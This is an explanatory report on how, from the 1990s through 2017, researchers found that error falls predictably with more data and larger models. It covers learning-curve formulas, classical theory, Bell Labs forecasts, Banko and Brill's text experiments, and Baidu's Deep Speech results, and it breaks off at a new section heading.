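# Scaling laws in early deep learning: the evidence from 2014 to 2017 that error falls predictably with data and model size

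## How a learning curve relates error, data and model size

A neural network is a program that learns a task from examples. During training, an algorithm gradually adjusts a large set of numbers in the network, called parameters, until its outputs come close to the right answers. Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers of calculation between input and output. In the early 2010s it became the dominant approach to speech and image recognition, and the people using it shared a rule of thumb that more data and bigger networks mean fewer mistakes. Between 2014 and 2017, several research groups quantified that rule. They wanted to know how much the error falls when a team doubles its training data or its number of parameters, and whether the team can predict this before it pays for recordings, labelling and computers. The regularities they found are now called scaling laws.

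### Learning curves and training curves

A learning curve plots a model's error on examples it has not seen against the amount of data it trained on. To draw one, researchers train a new model on each of several increasingly large portions of a training set, then test all the models on the same held-out examples. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) defines the curve more strictly, as the expected error over all the training sets of a given size that one could draw from the same source. Averaging over many sets reduces the effect of chance in which examples are drawn, but it requires more training runs, so with large networks researchers often settle for one run, or a few, at each size.

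A training curve is a different plot, which shows one model's error after each round of adjustment on a fixed set of data. Papers on neural networks often call this a learning curve too, and the two are easy to confuse because both slope downwards and level off. An engineer can use a training curve to decide when to stop a run, but it doesn't directly show how much another thousand hours of audio would reduce the error. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, argues that calling a curve "exponential" or "power-law" is meaningless without naming the quantity on the horizontal axis. Under textbook conditions, error can fall exponentially with the number of training steps but only as a power law with the number of examples.

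### The formula

Most of the work from this period fits its learning curves with some version of one equation:

error = α·m^(−β) + c

Here m is the amount of training data, counted in hours of speech, words of text or labelled images. The data exponent β sets how steeply the error falls as m grows. Some papers write β as a negative number, but the meaning is the same. As m grows, the error approaches the floor c but never falls below it. The constant α is the error above this floor that the formula gives at m = 1. Changing the unit of data, for example from hours of speech to minutes, therefore changes α but not β.

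The equation is an empirical fit to measurements. Viering and Loog reviewed decades of such fits and found that the version with a floor often did well. They also found curves that an exponential fits better, and some on which error rises with more data. They called the power law only "a good candidate" for deep networks, partly because few of the deep-learning studies had compared it with any other formula.

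Without the floor, the equation is a pure power law, and taking logarithms of both sides gives

log(error) = log(α) − β·log(m)

This is the equation of a straight line, so on axes where each step multiplies by ten, a pure power law falls in a straight line with slope −β, which can be extended with a ruler. Two systems with the same β but different α give parallel lines.

If β is 0.3, doubling the data multiplies the error by 2^(−0.3), or about 0.81, a cut of 19%. Ten times the data multiplies it by 10^(−0.3), almost exactly half. Each further halving takes another factor of ten, so cutting the error to an eighth takes a thousand times the data. An improved design that halves α reduces the error as much as a tenfold larger data set does. In general, halving the error takes 2^(1/β) times as much data: four times as much when β is 0.5, about a thousand times when it is 0.1, and about 20,000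 times when it is 0.07. Small differences in β therefore greatly change how much data a team must plan for.

The table applies this to an imaginary system that gets 20% of its answers wrong after 1,000 training examples, once with no floor and once with a floor of 4%.

| Training examples | Error, no floor | Error, floor of 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 20% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 12% |
| 100,000 | 5% | 8% |
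| 1,000,000 | 2.5% | 6% |
| 10,000,000 | 1.25% | 5% |

In the last column, the part of the error above the floor still halves at every step, from 16 points to 8, 4, 2 and 1, but the total error falls by less than half each time. On logarithmic axes, the curve for total error starts out shallower than the true exponent implies and keeps flattening.

The bend is hard to see from the first few points. A straight line drawn through the first and third points of the last column misses the second by less than a percentage point, and ordinary variation between training runs might well hide a gap that small. The line's slope is 0.2, not 0.3. Extended to ten million examples, it predicts an error of 3.2%. The true figure is 5%, and no amount of data would bring the system below 4%. A straight line over a modest range is therefore good evidence about errors within that range but weaker evidence about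 errors outside it.

### Three regions of a typical curve

The formula also fails for very small datasets. In the example without a floor, α is about 159%, so the formula predicts an error of about 159% after a single training example, though error cannot exceed 100%. Real curves start differently. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) sketched a typical curve with three regions in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, the Baidu study that applied one method to four fields.

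A network trained on very little data can do hardly better than guess. With 1,000 image categories, a random guess is wrong 99.9% of the time, and the Baidu team's image networks stayed near that error rate until they had roughly 25 images of each category. The learning curve is almost flat in this region, so a team that ran its pilot study there could easily conclude that more data does not help.

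The power-law region comes next. Here the curve is nearly straight on logarithmic axes, and its slope gives the exponent. Forecasting large experiments from small ones requires both to lie in this region.

Finally, the curve flattens at its floor. Hestness and colleagues had seen this on toy problems, and they had seen small networks level off. But they had not reached a floor set by the task itself in any of their real applications, so this part of the curve was still an inference in 2017, though a well-founded one.

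### Why curves flatten

A curve can level off because the model is too small or because the task is partly unpredictable. The remedies differ, so it helps to take the floor apart. Novikov gives the standard decomposition, which in words reads:

error = (best error that any model could reach) + (extra error from a limited class of models) + (extra error from limited data)

Only the last term shrinks as data grows. The floor c is the sum of the other two.

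A network with few parameters can store only so much about its task, and once it reaches that capacity, more examples no longer improve it. In the Baidu team's speech experiments, a network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at about 170 hours of audio. One with 6 million kept improving until about 860 hours, so three and a half times the parameters let it benefit from five times as much data. A network with 87 million parameters stayed close to the trend up to larger amounts of data. The small networks stopped improving because of their size, not because speech recognition had reached its lowest possible error, so a bigger network could reduce the error further.

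For this reason, researchers studying the effect of data usually increase the model size along with it. They train models of several sizes on each portion of the data, keep the best result, and join these results into a best-fit learning curve, whose straight section is longer than that of any single network. They usually describe how the best model size grows with another power law, parameters ∝ m^(β_p), where β_p is the model-size exponent. If β_p is 0.7, ten times the data requires about five times the parameters. If the data is held fixed instead, error plotted against the number of parameters also tends to fall and then flatten, because the limited data keeps it from falling further.

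The other part of the floor is irreducible error, which no model can remove. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) ask what word might follow "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully". It could be "blue", "green" or "clear", and even a reader with perfect English could not be sure which. Faulty labels have a similar effect. If 2% of the answers in a test set are wrong, a flawless system scores an error of 2%.

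A learning curve can flatten because the model is too small or because the error has reached the task's irreducible level. The curve alone doesn't show which, and papers sometimes confuse the two. *Learning Curves for Drug Response Prediction in Cancer Cell Lines* (2020), for instance, describes a model that exhausts its learning capacity and calls the resulting plateau irreducible. Training a larger network on the same data tests this directly. If the error drops, the first network was too small. If it doesn't, the task may have reached its limit, but the larger network may also have trained badly, which Hestness and colleagues found to be common at their largest sizes. They suggested human performance as a further check. The machine has not reached the irreducible error if people make fewer mistakes from the same input.

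### What counts as error

"Error" can refer to several measures, and an exponent for one does not carry over to another. The measures for language apply to two kinds of model that appear throughout the early studies. An n-gram model predicts the next word from counts of short word sequences in its training text, so a trigram model uses only the previous two words. A recurrent network processes text step by step and updates an internal state at each step, so it can use words from much further back. Its best-known form, the LSTM (long short-term memory), was the main design for speech and text before the Transformer, the architecture of today's large language models.

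Both assign a probability to every possible next word. The loss, or cross-entropy, is the model's average surprise at the words that actually came:

loss = −(1/N)·Σ ln(p_i)

where N is the number of words in the test and p_i is the probability that the model gave to the i-th of them. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and with logarithms to base 2 it is the bit. A model that gives the right word a probability of one quarter every time has a loss of 2 bits, or 1.39 nats. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, explains what the bits stand for: they are the smallest number needed to encode the text for someone who has the same model, so a better predictor is also a better compressor. Irreducible error has a simple form here. Nobody can predict a fair coin with an average loss below 1 bit per toss.

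Perplexity is the exponential of the loss per word in nats. The model in the last example has a perplexity of 4, so it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Jurafsky and Martin trained n-gram models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and measured a perplexity of 962 for a model that ignores context, 170 for one that uses the previous word, and 109 for one that uses the previous two. They add that perplexities are comparable only between models with the same vocabulary, and that a lower perplexity usually means better results in applications such as speech recognition.

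Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a drop of 0.1 nats in the loss lowers perplexity by about 10%, whatever the starting loss. If the loss follows a power law, perplexity does not, so the two cannot both be straight lines on log-log axes.

This measure is still in use. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed comparing AI developers by perplexity and gave the company's own figures. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, used those figures to calculate that the loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Their chart is not a learning curve, because its horizontal axis is release date, and data, model size and training methods all changed from one point to the next.

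The usual measure of error in speech recognition is the word error rate, which is the number of words the recogniser got wrong, left out or added, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. The textbook chapter *Automatic Speech Recognition* gives the example of a 13-word sentence from a telephone call with six words wrong, one missing and three added, which makes 10 errors and a rate of 76.9%. The rate can exceed 100% because added words count as errors.

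The character error rate is calculated the same way, but with letters and spaces instead of words. If someone says "we ate dinner late" and the machine writes "we ate diner late", the word error rate is 25% because one of the four words is wrong, but the character error rate is only 5.6% because one of the 18 characters is missing. Two speech results are comparable only when both are measured in the same units.

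## Before 2014: what theory predicted and what early experiments found

The exponent β determines how much more data a learner needs to reach a lower error. By the early 1990s, theorists could calculate β for simple learners without running experiments, and they nearly always got 0.5, 1 or 2. Over the next fifteen years, a few speech and language researchers plotted their results on real tasks against the amount of data, and most of their curves were far shallower than those exponents would give.

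### The simplest case: a coin

Hestness and colleagues analyze a very simple learning problem in an appendix. A learner sees n flips of a fair coin and estimates the probability of heads as k/n, where k is the number of heads. The true probability is 1/2, so the error is |k/n − 1/2|.

With two flips there are four equally likely sequences. Two of them contain one head and give exactly the right estimate. The other two give an estimate of 0 or 1, which is wrong by 0.5, so the expected error is 0.25. For larger n, write C(n, k) for the number of sequences that contain k heads. There are 2^n sequences in all, so

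expected error = (1/2^n)·Σ C(n, k)·|k/n − 1/2|

Take n to be even. For k below n/2, each term of the sum equals ½·[C(n−1, k) − C(n−1, k−1)], so neighbouring terms largely cancel. The terms above n/2 mirror those below. What remains is

expected error = C(n, n/2) / 2^(n+1)

Stirling's approximation for factorials turns this into

expected error ≈ 1/√(2πn)

The error is 0.040 at 100 flips and 0.020 at 400. Four times the data halves the error, so β = 0.5. The typical surplus of heads or tails grows only as √n, where n is the number of flips, so the error in the share of heads shrinks as 1/√n.

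The exponent also depends on how one measures the error. In the same experiment, the average squared error is exactly 1/(4n), so the exponent is 1.

### Where exponents of 1 and 2 come from

Most learning machines of the period made yes-or-no decisions. In *Four Types of Learning Curves*, Amari, Fujita and Shinomoto (1992) calculated how the probability of a wrong decision falls as such a machine sees more examples. They used methods from statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that derives the average behaviour of systems with very many parts, including the annealed approximation, which replaces the average of a logarithm with the logarithm of an average. They found four cases for large numbers of examples m. A "teacher" is whatever supplies the correct answers, and a stochastic machine answers partly at random.

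| Teacher | Machine | Error | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | Deterministic, with a single correct setting of its parameters | α/m | 1 |
| No mistakes | Deterministic, with a whole region of correct settings | α/m² | 2 |
| Noisy | Deterministic | α/√m | 0.5 |
| Noisy | Stochastic | c + α/m | 1, above a floor |

A toy problem shows why a perfect teacher makes learning faster. Suppose the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the teacher labels each one "low" or "high" according to a hidden cut-off. After m examples, the learner knows that the cut-off lies between the largest "low" number and the smallest "high" one, a gap about 2/m wide on average. A learner that guesses the middle of the gap will misjudge about 1/(2m) of new inputs, or 0.5% after 100 examples and 0.25% after 200. Because every label is correct, each example that falls in the gap narrows it, and doubling the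 data halves the error.

If no inputs ever fall between 0.4 and 0.6, and the hidden cut-off is somewhere in this gap, then any cut-off in the gap is correct. A learner that picks at random among the cut-offs consistent with its examples has a roughly 1/m chance of picking one outside the gap, and when it does, it gets roughly 1/m of inputs wrong. Its average error is therefore roughly 1/m², an exponent of 2. Noise lowers the exponent, to 0.5 for a deterministic machine, because the learner can't trust any single example and has to weigh many against each other, much as it does when it counts heads.

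Amari (1993), in *A Universal Theorem on Learning Curves*, proved that with a noiseless teacher the average predictive entropy, which is higher when the machine gives the right answer a lower probability, approaches d/m as m grows. Here d is the number of adjustable parameters and m is the number of training examples. The architecture matters only through d. By this formula, a machine with ten times the parameters needs ten times the data to reach the same entropy. Extra parameters bring no benefit because the theorem assumes that the machine can already reproduce the teacher exactly. That assumption may not hold on real tasks, where a larger network may succeed when a smaller one can't.

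Müller, Finke and colleagues, in *Large Scale Simulations for Learning Curves*, used a parallel supercomputer to test the predictions on small stochastic networks. The conditions were close to those the theory assumes, but the error followed the predicted 1/m decline only with many training examples. With a medium number, it fell faster.

### Guarantees for the worst case

Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis had instead wanted guarantees that would hold for any source of data. They measured the richness of a class of models by the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. This number is now called the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. Straight lines in a plane can divide three points into two groups in all eight possible ways, provided the points don't lie in a row. They can't divide any four points in all sixteen possible ways, so their VC dimension is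 3.

If some model in the class makes no mistakes, the guaranteed error shrinks roughly as V/m, where V is the VC dimension and m is the number of training examples. If none does, the excess over the best model's error shrinks roughly as √(V/m). These are again exponents of 1 and 0.5, with constants and logarithms left out. For large models, such bounds often guarantee nothing. With a VC dimension of 100,000 and 60,000 examples, √(V/m) is about 1.3, but an error rate can't exceed 1. Hestness and colleagues reviewed bounds of this kind by David Haussler and others and concluded that their assumptions are often too strict for real applications. The bounds typically require either that the class contain a model that fits the data correctly or that the amount of data far exceed the models' capacity.

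A worst-case bound can also differ from the learning curve of any single task. Devroye and Lugosi (1995), who derived lower bounds in terms of the VC dimension, point out that the hardest data source can be different for each sample size m, so the error on any one task may fall much faster than the bound. But they also cite a result that, for any learning method, there are data sources on which the error approaches its lowest possible value arbitrarily slowly. Mathematics alone therefore doesn't determine an exponent for real data, and one has to assume something about the task or measure the curve.

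### Forecasts at Bell Labs

Engineers at AT&T Bell Laboratories had a practical reason to measure learning curves. In the early 1990s they had 60,000 images of handwritten digits and too many candidate designs to train each one on the full set, which took three weeks for a new network. Comparing the candidates on a small subset was faster but risky, because learning curves can cross. *Learning Curves* (1993), by Cortes, Jackel and colleagues, sketched a case in which the best of three classifiers at 10,000 examples is no longer the best beyond 15,000.

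Their method used both the test error and the training error, which is the error on the examples the network has trained on. The training error starts low, because a network can fit a few examples closely, and rises as the examples multiply. Cortes and colleagues assumed that the two errors approach the same floor at the same rate from opposite sides:

test error = c + α·m^(−β)

training error = c − α·m^(−β)

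The two errors sum to 2c, a constant, and differ by 2α·m^(−β), a pure power law. On logarithmic axes, the sum is a horizontal line and the difference is a straight line with slope −β, so researchers can estimate all three constants from small training sets and extend the curve to larger ones. The floor is hard to estimate from the test curve alone because it barely bends the curve at first. Using the training error as well avoids much of this difficulty because it gives separate information about the floor.

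They first tried it on a simple classifier with 256 inputs that separated the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. Curves fitted to results from at most 2,560 examples gave what they called an excellent prediction of the errors up to 15,360 examples. A more realistic test compared LeNet, an early image-recognition network, with an enlarged version. After 12,000 images, it was already obvious that the enlarged network would do better on the full set, but the team wanted to know by how much, to decide whether the improvement justified three weeks of computing. From three training sizes, they predicted that the enlarged network's error at 60,000 images would be less than half that of the old one. After the full training, the measured error agreed well with the prediction.

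This was a scaling forecast in the modern sense, made with a neural network about twenty years before the Baidu studies. It was based on six measurements (two errors at each of three sizes), and the team reported only one such check at full scale with a multi-layer network. The classifiers were also small.

The fitted exponents ran from about 0.6 to 0.9, within the range of 0.5 to 1 that Cortes and colleagues said statistical mechanics predicts for tasks a network can't solve perfectly. They cited calculations by Sebastian Seung, Haim Sompolinsky and Naftali Tishby, which assume networks with many weights. Cortes and colleagues also found that tasks with higher error floors had smaller exponents, so networks learned harder tasks more slowly. No theory accounted for this pattern. They suspected that the limited number of inputs might be responsible, but left the question open.

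### Growing the network and the data together

The Bell Labs team varied the amount of data but kept each network's size fixed. In *Size Matters*, Ellis and Morgan (1999) varied both data and network size on a much harder problem, transcribing American news broadcasts. Their network had a single large hidden layer of calculating units between input and output. It took nine successive slices of sound as input and estimated the probability of each of 54 phonetic categories. Other parts of the recogniser turned these estimates into words.

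They found that performance improved when they enlarged the network and the training set together. For a limited training time, the best balance was about 25 training patterns per parameter. One of their larger configurations, a network with 4,000 hidden units and 13 sound measurements per slice, came close to this ratio. It had about 680,000 connection weights, and its 74 hours of speech provided about 16 million patterns, or 24 per weight.

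In *Some aspects of the ICSI 1998 Broadcast News effort*, slides for a November talk, Ellis (1998) gave results for three networks, each larger and trained on more speech than the last. The first had 2,000 hidden units, trained on 37 hours of speech in four days, and had a word error rate of 38.6%. Doubling both the units and the hours lowered the error rate to 35.3% and took seven days of training. A network with 8,000 units and 142 hours of speech reached 31.6% after 21 days. This last network also used newer training labels, which may account for some of the gain, rather than the larger network and dataset. Ellis and Morgan reported in 1999 that further doublings brought diminishing returns for the largest systems.

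If each doubling cut the error by the same proportion, the gains would also look like diminishing returns in percentage points, because 10% of a smaller error is a smaller number. Ellis and Morgan described a trend and a useful ratio, but their summary gives no formula for the error.

### A billion words of text

Banko and Brill, at Microsoft Research, wanted a better grammar checker. Before designing a new algorithm, they trained existing ones on far more text, and reported the results in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001). The task was to choose between commonly confused words, such as "then" and "than". Well-edited text already contains the right answers, so nobody had to label examples by hand. They collected a billion words, a thousand times more than anyone had used for this task, and trained four simple learning methods, none of them a multi-layer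 neural network, on growing portions of it.

Accuracy kept rising up to a billion words. Banko and Brill called the curves "log-linear" because accuracy rose in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of the number of words. For "then" and "than", accuracy went from 96.2% at a million words to 98.8% at a billion. For "among" and "between", it went from 81.8% to 90.2%. The thousandfold increase in data cut mistakes by a factor of 3.1 for the first pair and 1.9 for the second. An exponent of 0.5 would have cut them by a factor of 32.

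They also described the growth of the models' size as log-linear, but their log-log plot of it indicates a power law. Hestness and colleagues later estimated from this plot that β_p was about 0.72 for two of the methods, and they thought the error curves looked like power laws too.

Banko and Brill's companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, explained why others had missed the trend. On a linear axis, accuracy seemed to level off near a million words, the usual size of a training set at the time. Earlier studies of sentence parsing had shown similar apparent plateaus. Yet the worst method trained on about 20 million words beat the best method trained on one million. A method that simply memorised neighbouring words went from among the best at a million words to the worst at a billion, the kind of crossing Cortes and colleagues had warned about.

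Banko and Brill then examined a sample of the mistakes that one method still made after training on a billion words. In 57% of them, the nearby word that would have indicated the right answer had never appeared in training. Another 42% depended on context that the method's inputs didn't capture, and the remaining 1% were errors in the test text. These groups correspond roughly to the three sources of error in a learning curve: limited data, a limited model and the task's own noise. This suggests that more text could lower the error further but would leave nearly half of the remaining mistakes.

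These gains depended on correct labels, however. When Banko and Brill let their classifiers label new text, accuracy at choosing between "then" and "than" rose to 97.2% at 100 million words, then fell to 95.9% at 500 million. Van den Bosch's *All-word prediction as the ultimate confusable disambiguation* extended the task from a few confusable words to predicting every word in a text, and again found log-linear gains, with up to 30 million words of newswire.

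### Translation and trillions of words

The largest early experiments came from Google. Its translation system of the mid-2000s combined a translation model, which needed pairs of translated sentences, with an n-gram language model, which needed only text in the target language. Such text was plentiful, and in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (2007), Brants, Popat and colleagues trained language models with as many as 300 billion n-grams on up to 2 trillion tokens (words and punctuation marks).

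Franz Och, one of the team, had already shown similar results in a 2005 keynote. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) reproduces his slide, a bar chart in which translation quality rises with every increase in language-model data. The measure was BLEU, which scores a translation by how many short word sequences it shares with human translations. According to Saphra and colleagues, each equal gain in the score required doubling the data.

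These results give no β, because BLEU is not an error rate and is only indirectly related to the language model's own loss. They did show that a steady trend could continue into the trillions of words. Saphra and colleagues caution that such a trend is limited as a forecast, since nothing in the curve for n-gram models would have indicated that neural translation would abruptly replace this whole family of systems.

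### An early extrapolation for speech

The longest extrapolation of the period, in Moore's *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2003), led to a pessimistic conclusion. Moore estimated how much training speech a recogniser would need to match a human listener, at a time when machines made about ten times as many errors as people. Published measurements were scarce, but Lori Lamel and colleagues had trained recognisers on increasing amounts of broadcast news. In one series, the word error rate fell from 26.4% with 8 hours of speech to 21.0% with 140 hours. Moore plotted such results against the logarithm of the hours, saw nearly straight lines and extended them.

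The lines approached zero error at between 600,000 and 10 million hours of speech. Moore estimated that a ten-year-old has heard about 10,000 hours of speech and an 80-year-old about 150,000, so the machine would need 4 to 70 human lifetimes of listening. Moore concluded that collecting more data was not a satisfactory route to human performance and that the field needed methods that "would alter the slope". Moore had made the same argument in 2001 in *There's No Data Like More Data*, which called for "more structured models".

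The extrapolation is unreliable because a straight line like Moore's eventually predicts negative error. A power law with an exponent of 0.08, drawn through the first and last results of the same series, passes within half a percentage point of the others, and so does the straight line. At 10 million hours, the straight line gives an error of about zero and the power law gives nearly 9%. The measurements covered less than a twentyfold range of data, which was too narrow to show which was right.

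The extrapolation also depends on which points are used. In another of Lamel's series, the error fell from 33.3% at 1 hour to 20.7% at 33 hours and 18.0% at 123. With hours on a logarithmic scale, a straight line through the results at 1 and 123 hours reaches zero error at about 35,000 hours, while one through the results at 33 and 123 hours reaches it at about 800,000. The rest of the system affected the error too. With 135 hours of automatically labelled speech, the error was 23.4% when the recogniser's language model was trained on over a billion words, and 37.4% when it was trained on 1.8 million. Moore's figures are therefore estimates for one recogniser design with its other parts unchanged, and don't set a limit on speech recognition in general.

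### The exponents nobody had fitted

Neither Moore nor Banko and Brill fitted a power law to their results, but their published figures allow a rough comparison with theory. The exponents below are calculated from the first and last result of each series, assuming that error has no floor above zero.

| Results | Range of data | Error | Implied β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellis, speech, with growing networks | 37 to 142 hours | 38.6% to 31.6% | 0.15 |
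| Banko and Brill, "then" and "than" | 1 million to 1 billion words | 3.8% to 1.2% | 0.16 |
| Banko and Brill, "among" and "between" | 1 million to 1 billion words | 18.2% to 9.8% | 0.09 |
| Moore, speech, transcribed data | 1 to 123 hours | 33.3% to 18.0% | 0.13 |
| Moore, speech, automatically labelled data | 8 to 140 hours | 26.4% to 21.0% | 0.08 |

Two points are not enough to show that a curve is straight, and if error has a floor above zero, the true exponents are larger. Such a floor probably explains part of the gap between these values and the 0.6 to 0.9 found by Cortes and colleagues, who estimated the floor separately. Even so, all five exponents are less than a third of the smallest in the classical theory. Halving the error takes about a hundred times the data at β = 0.15, compared with four times at β = 0.5.

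Only Ellis used neural networks, which had a single hidden layer and formed one component of a larger recogniser. By 2013 nobody had established whether large networks with many layers followed a power law on real tasks, over what range of data, or with what exponent. The exponents that Hestness and colleagues measured in 2017, between 0.07 and 0.35, were well below those the theorists had derived.

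## 2014 to 2015: speech recognition at Baidu

The Chinese search company Baidu built two speech recognisers at its Silicon Valley AI Lab, Deep Speech (December 2014) and Deep Speech 2 (December 2015). The lab used Deep Speech 2 to measure a learning curve for a large network with many layers on a real task. Dario Amodei, who worked on Deep Speech 2 and now heads the AI company Anthropic, has since traced his belief in scale to this work.

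### One network in place of a pipeline

A conventional speech recogniser of the early 2010s chained together separate parts. One part turned sound into hand-designed features, an acoustic model matched the features to phonemes (the basic sounds of a language), and a pronunciation dictionary assembled the phonemes into words. Other parts adjusted for the speaker's voice or for noise. Neural networks had taken over the acoustic model, as in Ellis and Morgan's broadcast-news system, but specialists still built and tuned much of the rest. More training speech improves only the parts that learn from it, so it may not fix mistakes caused by the dictionary.

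*Deep Speech* (Hannun, Case and colleagues, 2014) replaced most of the chain with a single five-layer recurrent network. Its input is a spectrogram, which records how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. For each slice of time, the network gives a probability to every letter, the space, the apostrophe, and a "blank" that means no new letter.

A transcript does not mark when the speaker uttered each letter, so the team trained the network with an existing method called connectionist temporal classification. It adds up the probabilities of all the timings that would spell the right transcript:

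loss = −ln Σ(timings) Π(slices) p(symbol in that slice)

The method merges repeated letters and drops blanks, written here as hyphens, so the five-slice outputs "c-aat", "cc-at" and "ca-t-" all count as "cat". Nobody has to align sound and text by hand, so any recording with a transcript can serve as training data.

The team also kept the network simple so that it would run fast. It had a single recurrent layer and no LSTM units, and it mostly performed large matrix multiplications, which graphics processors (GPUs) do well. With several GPUs, the system could process 2,300 hours of speech in a few hours. A team could now vary the hours of speech or the number of parameters, keep nearly everything else fixed, and measure the effect on error.

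The network spelled words by sound, writing "bostin" for "boston", so a separate n-gram language model trained only on text helped choose the final words. When the lab submitted Deep Speech 2 to the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), two of the three reviewers questioned the label "end-to-end" because of this separate model. The language model also affects the learning curves, because it stayed the same while the speech data grew.

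### More speech, and added noise

The labelled speech collections available to the team held 80, 300 and 2,000 hours. Hannun and colleagues collected another 5,000 hours, read aloud by 9,600 people, and then added noise to make the recordings more varied.

The team added noise to its speech recordings. A network can memorise a short loop of noise and subtract it, so 1,000 hours of noisy speech need roughly 1,000 hours of distinct noise. The team made this noise by layering many short clips from public videos, rejecting clips whose mix of frequencies differed too much from real noisy recordings. They also played loud noise through people's headphones during recording, because people change their pitch and inflection in noisy places. The network trained on the data 15 to 20 times with new noise each time, which the team counted as over 100,000 hours of novel audio.

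To test the effect of added noise, Baidu researchers trained one network on 5,000 hours of plain speech and another on the same speech plus noise. The added noise lowered the word error rate on 100 noisy test recordings from 28.7% to 22.6%. On 100 clean recordings, the two networks' error rates were similar, at 9.2% and 9.0%. The number of recorded hours therefore does not fully describe a training set.

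Deep Speech also provides an early comparison of data sizes on a standard test of telephone conversations. The system's word error rate was 25.9% when trained on 300 hours of calls and 16.0% when trained on 2,300 hours. If data alone had caused the drop, β would be about 0.24. But the 300-hour system was a single network, while the 2,300-hour system averaged the outputs of four somewhat larger ones, so some of the improvement came from the models.

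Hannun and colleagues also listed results for a conventional system by Andrew Maas and others, in which a neural network supplied only the acoustic model. Its error rate was 20.5% with the 300 hours of calls and 19.9% with 2,000 hours from a similar collection. It was clearly better than Hannun and colleagues' own system on the smaller dataset but clearly worse on the larger one. A lab that compared the two approaches only on 300 hours would have dropped the one that later won. Cortes and colleagues had warned in 1993 that the ranking of two systems can reverse as the amount of data grows.

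### Five training sets

For *Deep Speech 2* (2015), Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues enlarged the English training set to 11,940 hours. About 3,600 of these came from long recordings with unreliable transcripts. Software cut the recordings at silences and discarded pieces whose text did not match the sound. This lowered the transcripts' word error rate from 17% to 5% while keeping more than half of the pieces.

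A single training run would have taken three to six weeks on one GPU. The team wrote its own software to spread the work over 8 or 16 GPUs, which cut the time to three to five days. This made it practical to train the same network several times just to see how the amount of data affected the results.

The Baidu researchers trained a network with 68 million parameters on the full dataset and on random samples of 1%, 10%, 20% and 50% of it. The network had nine layers, seven of them recurrent. Training made up to 20 passes through the data, but usually stopped earlier, based on the error on held-out speech. The researchers used two tests of 2,048 clips each. The "regular" test was mostly people reading aloud, and the "noisy" test came from CHiME, a public collection of speech in places such as buses and cafés.

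| Hours of training speech | Word error, regular | Word error, noisy |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 29.23% | 50.97% |
| 1,200 | 13.80% | 22.99% |
| 2,400 | 11.65% | 20.41% |
| 6,000 | 9.51% | 15.90% |
| 12,000 | 8.46% | 13.59% |

Amodei and colleagues wrote that the error follows a power law on both tests, falling by about 40% for each tenfold increase in data (a β of 0.22). They also noted that the error on noisy speech stays about 60% above the error on regular speech. More data therefore reduces both errors by the same proportion. They inferred from these measurements that a speech system "will continue to improve with more labeled training data".

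One ICML reviewer found it unsurprising that more data helped, because others had already shown this for networks of this type, and asked for more analysis of the scaling. The paper does not include a fitted curve or the spread between repeated runs.

### A bend in the line

This report calculated the following reductions from the table published by Amodei and colleagues. On the regular test, the error fell by 53% between 120 and 1,200 hours of training data and by 39% between 1,200 and 12,000. On the noisy test, it fell by 55% and 41%. The published figure of 40% describes the second tenfold step well but not the first. A pure power law would give the same percentage for both steps, so the error does not follow one over the whole range.

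A floor would produce such a bend. Suppose that each of three training sets is ten times the size of the one before, and that they give errors e₁, e₂ and e₃. If the error follows a power law above a floor c, the part above the floor must shrink by the same factor at each step:

(e₁ − c)/(e₂ − c) = (e₂ − c)/(e₃ − c)

Solving for the floor gives

c = (e₁·e₃ − e₂²)/(e₁ + e₃ − 2·e₂)

Fitting the curve to the error rates of 29.23%, 13.80% and 8.46% gives a floor of about 5.6% and a β of about 0.46. For the two measurements not used in the fit, the curve gives 11.6% at 2,400 hours and 9.5% at 6,000, both within a tenth of a percentage point of the measured values. The table compares the curve with a straight line through the results at 1,200 and 12,000 hours.

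| Hours | Measured | Straight line, 39% per tenfold | Curve with a 5.6% floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 29.2% | 22.5% | 29.2% |
| 1,200 | 13.8% | 13.8% | 13.8% |
| 2,400 | 11.7% | 11.9% | 11.6% |
| 6,000 | 9.5% | 9.8% | 9.5% |
| 12,000 | 8.5% | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| 120,000 | not measured | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The two formulas differ by at most 0.3 percentage points between 1,200 and 12,000 hours of data, but by 1.4 points at 120,000 hours. The exponent β also depends on the formula. It is close to the 0.5 of classical theory with a floor, and less than half of that without one.

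This fit is fragile because it has three constants and only five points, and it depends heavily on the smallest training set. If the error at 120 hours had been 25% instead of 29%, the same formula would give a floor of 3.6%. The 29% might well be too high, since a network with 68 million parameters is large for 120 hours of speech, and a smaller or more carefully tuned one could have done better.

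*Test-Time Compute Scaling for ASR with Depth-Conditioned Looped Transformers* (2026) gives some evidence against this explanation. With the training set kept at 100 hours, widening a speech recogniser's network cut its error on clean read speech from 11.3% to 9.0%, so a large network does not necessarily do badly on so little data. Increasing the training set to 960 hours then cut the error by more than half, much like the first step in the Baidu table.

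The results on noisy speech are weaker evidence for a floor. The same formula gives a floor of 8.8%, but its curve misses the measured error at 2,400 hours by 1.4 percentage points. A straight line through the results at 1,200 and 12,000 hours misses it by 0.8 points, so the results show no clear bend beyond 1,200 hours.

Even a close fit would not establish the true floor. *A Differential Theory of Quality-Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection* (2026) makes the general point that fitting an irreducible error does not measure it, because the fitted value depends on the assumed shape of the curve. The 5.6% describes the pattern in five results and does not show how well anyone could recognise this speech.

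### Whether the network was too small

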